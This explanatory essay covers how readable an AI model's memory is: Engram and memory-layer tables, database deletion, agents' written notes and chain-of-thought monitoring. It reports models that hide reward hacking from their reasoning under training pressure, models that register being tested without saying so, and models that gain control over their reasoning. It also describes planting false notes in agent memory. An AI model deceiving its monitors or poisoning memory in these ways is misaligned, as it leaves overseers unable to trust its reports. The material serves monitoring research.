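Engram doesn't store the phrases it uses to look up rows. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases, so in a table with 16 million rows, an average of about 600 phrases share each row, although most never occur. An auditor can calculate which rows "capital of France" uses, but she can't recover the phrases from a row. "France's capital city is" uses different rows, even though both phrases concern the same fact.

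She could apply the J-lens to a row to get a list of words, as Shone and Dunlap did with neurons. She would then have to test that interpretation, which she would not need to do for a row that pairs France and Capital with Paris.

| Question | Database of written facts | Memory layer | Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone list the contents? | Yes, though the weights may hold other facts | Only as vectors | Only as vectors, without the phrases |
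| Can someone find a given item? | Yes, by searching for it | Partly, by recording which slots related sentences use | Partly, by calculating the rows for an exact phrase |
| Can someone show that an item is absent? | For the database, yes; for the weights, no | No, since a search always returns the nearest slots | No, since every phrase has rows |
| Can someone change an item everywhere at once? | Yes, if no other row implies it | Not reliably, since wordings use different slots | No, only where the chosen phrases occur |
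| Does what someone reads drive behaviour? | Usually, because the model learns to copy it | There is no text to read, but researchers can change slots and observe the effect | The same, and some models ignore the table |

### Updating a few slots at a time

Unreadable slots can still be useful for adding knowledge. Ordinary finetuning changes weights that the model needs for other things, and it often forgets some of what it knew. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, changed only the slots that a new fact uses much more than other text does. They score each slot with

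(share of this batch's lookups) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

where B is the number of batches of general text they compare against, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that takes 2 per cent of the lookups but also appears in all 1,000 batches scores 0.02 × log(1) = 0, so it stays as it is. It probably helps with grammar or something equally general. A slot that takes 0.1 per cent of the lookups and appears in 9 batches scores 0.001 × log(100.1) ≈ 0.0046.

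The researchers taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 facts in sequence. At each step they updated only the 500 slots with the highest scores, about half a million numbers. Afterwards the model's accuracy on NaturalQuestions, which it had not trained on, was 11 per cent lower. The drop was 89 per cent when they finetuned the whole model and 71 per cent with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices. Updating only selected slots used a different optimiser from the other two methods, but it also caused less forgetting when all three used the same one.

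The experiment also shows roughly how widely a memory layer spreads a fact. Lin and colleagues counted the slots that a question shares with every paraphrase of its answer, and typically found between 100 and 500. They found 169 for the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*, but changing 25 slots was enough for the model to answer "Vienna". So an update can succeed without changing most of the slots involved, much as an edit in one MLP layer can override what other layers contribute.

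*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to open models that were trained without them and uses a different score to select slots. These models also kept more of their earlier abilities than densely finetuned ones.

Engram's rows allow even more local changes. *User as Engram* (2026) writes facts about one user into the rows for a chosen phrase, and the change takes effect only where the text triggers a lookup of those rows. Other phrases that share a row could also be affected. *EngramEdit* (2026) avoids this by keeping a separate correction for each exact phrase and adding it whenever the phrase occurs. The original table stays fixed, so EngramEdit overrides old information without deleting it.

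### What remains after someone deletes a row

Deleting a fact from a database takes one operation, whereas unlearning in ordinary models often only hides the knowledge. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors. After they removed the entries for 5 per cent of the data, a statistical test found no difference between the model's answers and those of a model that had never trained on those entries, though the test can miss small differences. Deletion did not affect the model's other abilities.

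For real facts, researchers have switched the whole database off and looked at what the network still knows.

| Model and test | Ordinary model | With database | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 382 million parameters: T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| The same model: FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360 million parameters: T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
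| The same model: TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| The same model: FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

The models clearly rely on their databases, since every score drops without them. But the scores do not fall to zero, and on some tests they remain close to or above those of an ordinary model. Some of the remaining correct answers must be guesses. In one T-REx item, a man is described as "an Indian" and the correct next word is "actor", which a model could get right without knowing anything about him. The rest may come from facts that the network absorbed anyway, because the model trained in the usual way on any fact the annotation missed. A model that had never seen these facts would show how much guessing explains, but the comparison models had all trained on them.

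Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, found far less in the weights. They deleted facts one at a time, along with entries stating the same fact under other names, and questioned the 382-million-parameter model with retrieval on and off. With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11 per cent of 12,228 trials.

The gap between 0.11 and 38.5 per cent comes at least partly from differences between the tests. T-REx accepts the right word among the first five, while the audit required an exact answer, which the model gave 33 to 46 per cent of the time even with the database intact. The audit's settings also pushed the model to start a lookup, and a model that has learned to copy what a lookup returns may not fall back on its own memory when the lookup fails. The low figure is therefore good evidence about how the model behaves after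 a deletion, but weaker evidence about what its weights contain. Deeb and Roger's retraining test would be harder to pass.

The model gave deleted answers more often with retrieval on, because other rows supplied them. After Raeesi and Roed deleted the row giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the search found a row giving it as the seat of government, and the model answered as before. In another database, the closest remaining row named the country's largest city, so the model gave New York City as the capital.

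Of the deleted answers, 0.7 per cent survived in the original database and 13.6 per cent survived in databases that the researchers had filled with such near-duplicates. Their program returned the closest row even when it was a poor match. Zhao and colleagues' version normally returns "unknown" in that case, which might prevent some of these errors. Raeesi and Roed suggest storing every paraphrase as a pointer to a single record, so that one deletion removes them all. An auditor can at least use the retrieval log to find the row that produced an answer and delete that row too.

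### When the row and the weights disagree

An ordinary language model doesn't always follow a database row that contradicts its weights, such as one that gives Lyon as the capital of France when the weights favour "Paris". *Task Matters* (2025) gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned, in tasks where they should have followed the passage. Every model did worse than with passages that agreed with its knowledge. GPT-5.2 lost about 31 percentage points when the contradiction was implausible, the largest drop on these tasks. When a task called only for the model's own knowledge, a contradictory passage also lowered its score, and a more plausible passage lowered it more.

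One study of how networks settle such conflicts found some attention heads that favour the text and others that favour the weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that later work found these heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably make a model follow its database.

Training a model to copy retrieved facts should weaken its tendency to answer from its weights instead. Feldman and colleagues analysed their model's errors on questions about lesser-known subjects and found that most came from retrieving the wrong entry and some from not retrieving at all. The model rarely misused a fact it had retrieved. But on most of these questions, the database and the weights probably agreed or the weights held no answer, so the result doesn't show what the model would do when the two conflict, as they do for Lyon.

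### What does not fit into rows

Zhao and colleagues' database stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a value. This format suits birthdays and capitals, but an explanation of why a war began is hard to split up this way. Using models with 355 million parameters, they compared their method with retrieval-augmented generation, which puts whole passages into an ordinary model's prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation scored higher on T-REx, 75.8 against 58.7 per cent, but lower on biographies, 20.1 against 23.9. Feldman and colleagues' free-text entries cover more kinds of facts, though each is still a short answer to one question.

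Skills are harder to move out of the weights than facts. Lin and colleagues doubt that retrieval would help much with reasoning or programming, where it is hard to know which stored item to retrieve for a given problem. They hope that updating memory slots could eventually teach a model such skills, but they have tested this only with facts.

Tables inside the network mix facts with skills from the start. Engram improved reasoning more than recall of trivia, and some memory slots seem to serve grammar. When Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram's table, the model kept only 29 per cent of its TriviaQA score but between 81 and 93 per cent of its reading comprehension scores. They conclude that the table is the main store of factual knowledge. But the later layers may still hold many of the facts, and the model may fail to retrieve them because it can't recognise the names in the question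 without the table. The result is also harder to interpret because the model had never trained without its table.

Researchers have so far tested the readable designs only at a small scale, with fewer than 400 million parameters for models trained from scratch. A larger network has more room to memorise whatever the annotation misses. If it does, its database could list every annotated fact correctly and still omit facts stored in the weights.

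## Agents that keep written notes, and what their notes leave out

Readable memory doesn't require a specially trained network. An agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly and connects to tools, such as a browser or a file system. It can write notes in plain English and read them in a later session. Its weights don't change between sessions, and it can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the notes are often its only record of earlier work.

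*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) lists many forms of this memory, including logs of past episodes, reflections, short lessons drawn from experience and libraries of skills. For example, Claude Opus 4 wrote itself a navigation guide while playing Pokémon in 2025, as *Claude 4 You* recounts. Such a file contains what the agent chose to write down, whereas a database built into a model's training holds facts that developers extracted in advance.

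### From writing a note to using it

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple agent of this kind that answers multiple-choice questions. A user might tell it, for example, that the capital of Australia is Canberra.

1. After the conversation, the part of the program that updates the memory stores the statement.
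2. Weeks later, someone asks the agent to choose Australia's capital from four cities. The model decides whether it needs more information.
3. If it does, the agent searches its memory, a knowledge base or a set of stored examples, and finds the note.
4. The model reads the question together with the note and picks an answer.

Anyone can follow the note until the last step. They can print the whole file, search it for "Canberra" and correct the entry. If the program keeps old versions, they can also see when the entry changed and what it replaced. Notes can also hold plans, reasons and procedures, which are hard to fit into the rows of a database. In the last step, the note becomes part of the model's activations, where it is as hard to follow as anything else the model reads.

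Someone who can print an agent's notes may also not know what is in them, because there can be too many to read. An agent that writes 100 notes of 50 words each day produces about 1.8 million words a year. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 120 hours to read them, and a company may run thousands of agents. In practice the reader has to search the notes or have another model summarise them. A search for "Canberra" misses a note that reads "the capital isn't Sydney, it's the smaller city inland". Even if the search finds nothing because no note mentions the capital, that fact is probably still stored in the model's weights.

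### Whether the agent acts on what it wrote

The most direct test is to change the notes and see whether the agent behaves differently. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* altered what the multiple-choice agent had stored before it saw the questions, and found that this can significantly change its final answers. So notes can affect behaviour, at least in multiple-choice tasks.

Agents don't always act on the correct information when they have it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents that use tools and checked separately whether the right information reached the model and whether the model acted on it. On the hardest tasks, one memory system retrieved the correct, most recent value in 55 cases, but the agent did not act on it in 25 of them, or 45 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to nearly 60 per cent. Better retrieval hardly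 changed it. Agents that had the full transcript of earlier sessions also did not use up to half of the facts when a task involved several.

A developer who measured only how often the search finds the right note would have missed this. An auditor who read the notes would also have been misled, expecting the agent to act on values it ignored.

The opposite error is to credit a note with an action that the agent would have taken anyway. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) studied agents whose notes link to the runs (records of earlier attempts) they came from, and it used strict rules to judge whether an agent had used a run. The judge first establishes what the agent already had from its other notes, its instructions, the task and its observations so far. A run counts as used only if the agent says it took information from that run or acts on something that only the run supplies. Mentioning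 the information isn't enough. These rules still rely partly on the agent's own account, so changing the note and repeating the task is the stronger test.

### Summaries, stale entries and planted ones

Agents also rewrite their notes to keep them short, and each rewrite can lose information. Here is an invented example from an assistant that arranges meetings.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| What the user said in March | "I can't do Fridays until my course ends in June, unless it's urgent." |
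| First note | Dana: no Friday meetings until June (course) |
| After merging with other notes | Dana doesn't meet on Fridays |

In September, the assistant turns down a Friday meeting that Dana would have accepted. The last note is readable, but an auditor couldn't tell from it that the note once had an end date and an exception. The auditor could recover them only if the program had kept the older text.

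*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* found that notes can go wrong in this way when a model keeps revising them. Agents often benefited from individual past episodes but did not reliably turn them into lessons that stayed useful. In one experiment, agents worked through a stream of ARC-AGI tasks (visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples) and could keep an episode, delete it or merge it into a summary. They mostly kept the episodes and did better than agents that had to summarise. The paper therefore recommends storing episodes separately from the lessons drawn from them, instead of rewriting both together.

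Keeping everything makes the store larger and even harder to read. Linking short lessons to the original records is a compromise, since a reader can start with a lesson and open the record when it matters. Links also seem to help the agents. According to the subtitle of *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, notes linked to their evidence reduce the harm that memory can do.

Notes also go out of date. *When Does Memory Help?* tested agents whose memory had been corrupted with stale records. The harm was largest for an agent with a hybrid memory, and this was the only effect that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Contradictory and irrelevant entries had small effects, though the experiment was only a pilot. How a system writes its notes may also matter. One system did worse with stale records when a language model extracted the facts than when fixed text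 patterns did, because the model was more flexible and accepted corrupted records that the patterns had rejected.

An outsider can exploit this by telling the agent something false and letting it write the note. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, the false information entered the agent's memory through earlier interactions. A false claim in an ordinary conversation disappears when the conversation ends, but if someone persuades the agent to record that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the entry will look like any other and can affect every later session in which the agent retrieves it.

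A planted note is easier to deal with than a false fact in the weights. If each entry records its source and date, an investigator can find everything that came from the same conversation and remove it. She then has to look for notes the agent derived from the false one, such as a travel plan that sends Dana to Sydney to visit Australia's parliament. Deleting the original note doesn't correct those, just as editing the Eiffel Tower's location in a model's weights leaves related facts unchanged.

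### Chain of thought as written working memory

Agents also write text for much shorter-term use. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text serves as working memory because the model reads the earlier lines as it works out the next one. To calculate 17 × 24, a model might write "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68" before adding the two.

Developers read this text, or have other models read it, to look for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. An expert quoted in *Fortune* (Kahn, 2026) said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to piece together what had happened.

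The text can still leave out what determined the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If a model changed its answer to C with the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

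Both models date from early 2025, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. A model that has to plan a long attack may not be able to leave so much out. Still, the study shows that a sensible-looking argument for C can omit the reason the model chose it. Anthropic's auditors cite this result as one reason they treat written reasoning cautiously. To explain why a model did something harmful, they also look at nearby runs and at how its behaviour changes when they remove parts of the situation.

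### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers who see a model write about cheating may want to penalise such text in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what can happen when they do, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

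During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

If the features of the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Counting suspicious words would have made the problem appear to shrink by more than half while it was growing.

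In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

Less direct pressure can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained open models on tasks where they could cheat. Some of the training included a KL penalty, a common way to keep a model's output close to what it would have written before training. Under this penalty, the models learned to cheat while their chains of thought described solving the problem honestly. One possible explanation is that the original models rarely wrote about cheating, so such text was penalized heavily, while a normal-looking explanation was barely penalized. The same could happen to an agent's notes if developers scored the agent on how harmless its notes look.

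Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models explicitly for this, which made their behaviour easier to predict from their chains of thought. This worked both for models whose reasoning had become less informative and for others. The paper distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the chain of thought omits the relevant information, contains it in a form nobody can easily understand, or states it clearly but the monitor misjudges it. A better monitor can help only with the last two, because it cannot read what the model never wrote. Researchers do not yet know how well the gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade its monitors.

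### Models that need to write less

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why written reasoning should be informative about a model's calculation. While an ordinary transformer produces a token, information moves only upwards through its layers. If a calculation needs more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, so for hard tasks the text is part of the calculation. On easier tasks the model may tend to write out its reasoning without needing to, which makes the text a less reliable guide to the calculation.

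Suppose a model has 50 layers and each step of a calculation uses five of them. The model can do ten steps in a row without writing, so a 40-step task would force it to write at least three times, after steps 10, 20 and 30. A model that fits more steps into each pass through the layers needs to write less, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning is shorter and less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra seems more able to work without writing out its reasoning, and less likely to do so. When it writes at length, monitors can judge its behaviour from the text almost as well as before, except on a smaller set of tests.

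The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition mathematics problems with no written reasoning, rating the problems' difficulty by time. Astra solved half of the problems at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high, since Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. It also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style, with more unclear phrases, although people can generally still follow it.

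A model can also shape its reasoning on request. The institute asked models to follow a rule about how they write their chain of thought, and Astra did so in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. A harmless-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence when a model has more of this control, though having the control doesn't mean that a model uses it to deceive anyone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company has seen no evidence of Astra hiding one line of reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else.

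People outside the company that runs a model may see even less of its reasoning. They usually get a summary instead of the original, and in the institute's tests of long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing.

Researchers disagree about why Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's staff attribute this to greater capability, and deny that it came from pressure on the chain of thought or from the model's architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, accepts that capability explains much of it but argues that the drop in monitorability is too large to fit the earlier trend. It also points out that in OpenAI's earlier research, further training made models worse at controlling their reasoning, whereas Astra is much better at it. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because OpenAI does not offer the public Astra with its reasoning switched off.

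Developers can choose a different architecture or training method if the current ones make written reasoning less informative. But if greater capability alone is enough to cause this, written reasoning will become less informative as models improve, even when developers do everything they can to prevent it.

### The case against text

The best argument for keeping memory in text is that people can already read it without a dictionary of features or a second model, and can change it with a text editor. Korbak and colleagues conclude that developers should consider how their training and architecture decisions affect readability, and should treat monitoring as one safeguard among others because it is imperfect.

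The main objection is the computing power required, since every written token takes another pass through the network. Kahn describes an alternative called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, in which the model passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. In the example with 50 layers, running a block of 20 of them four times instead of once gives the effect of 110 layers. The model could then do 22 steps without writing, and the 40-step task would need only one written result. Studies Kahn cites found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

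OpenAI uses recurrent depth in part of Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies may go further. Hiding the reasoning also has a commercial advantage, because competitors can train their own models on reasoning they can read.

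Text also loses detail. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. An activation of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, as much as nearly 4,000 tokens. Most of that capacity probably holds nothing useful, but even the long descriptions that natural language autoencoders write lose 20 to 40 per cent of the activation's variance. An agent that could store vectors would keep more of what it had computed, and might prefer them for things that are hard to put into words, such as a face or a writing style.

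If an agent stored its memory as a file of vectors, an auditor would face all the problems of reading a network. She can delete a model's working memory by ending the session, but the file could also influence the agent for months afterward without anyone being able to read it. Developers could reduce the risk by requiring a written note for every stored vector, though they would then have to check that each note matches its vector.

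### Checking notes against activations

Tools that read activations can reveal what a model didn't write. Anthropic examined test sessions of Claude Mythos Preview using models that put activations into words. In about 29 per cent of the sessions, Mythos Preview represented that it was in a test without saying so, according to *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, an account of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

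Such tools could also help explain why the agents in *When Does Memory Help?* ignored 25 correct values. Researchers could change the value in a note and use the J-lens to check whether the activations change too. If they don't, the model probably never took in the value. If the new value appears in the readout but the action stays the same, the model took it in but something else outweighed it. The first problem calls for presenting notes differently, which wouldn't solve the second.

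Researchers can also use a model's written reasoning to check descriptions of its activations. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning included suspicions that were missing from the descriptions of its activations.

An auditor who uses two imperfect methods can estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose the written reasoning mentions a suspicion of being tested in 40 sessions, activation readings show it in 30, and 20 sessions appear in both groups. The readings found half of the 40 sessions identified from the text. If they found half of all such sessions, there are about 60 in total. The two methods together found 50, so about ten remain undetected.

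This calculation assumes that neither method gives false alarms and that a suspicion missing from the text is no harder to find in the activations than one the text states. The second assumption may well be false, in which case the true number would be higher than 60. Both methods could miss a weak suspicion, and training that teaches a model to keep a thought out of its text might also make the thought harder to read in the activations.

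Old notes are harder to check, because the activations that produced them disappeared when the session ended. If an agent wrote in March that a supplier was unreliable, nobody can check in September what the model represented when it wrote that, unless the program saved the activations or can repeat the session exactly. An auditor can test how the note affects the model now, and can compare the note with the original records if the agent kept them.
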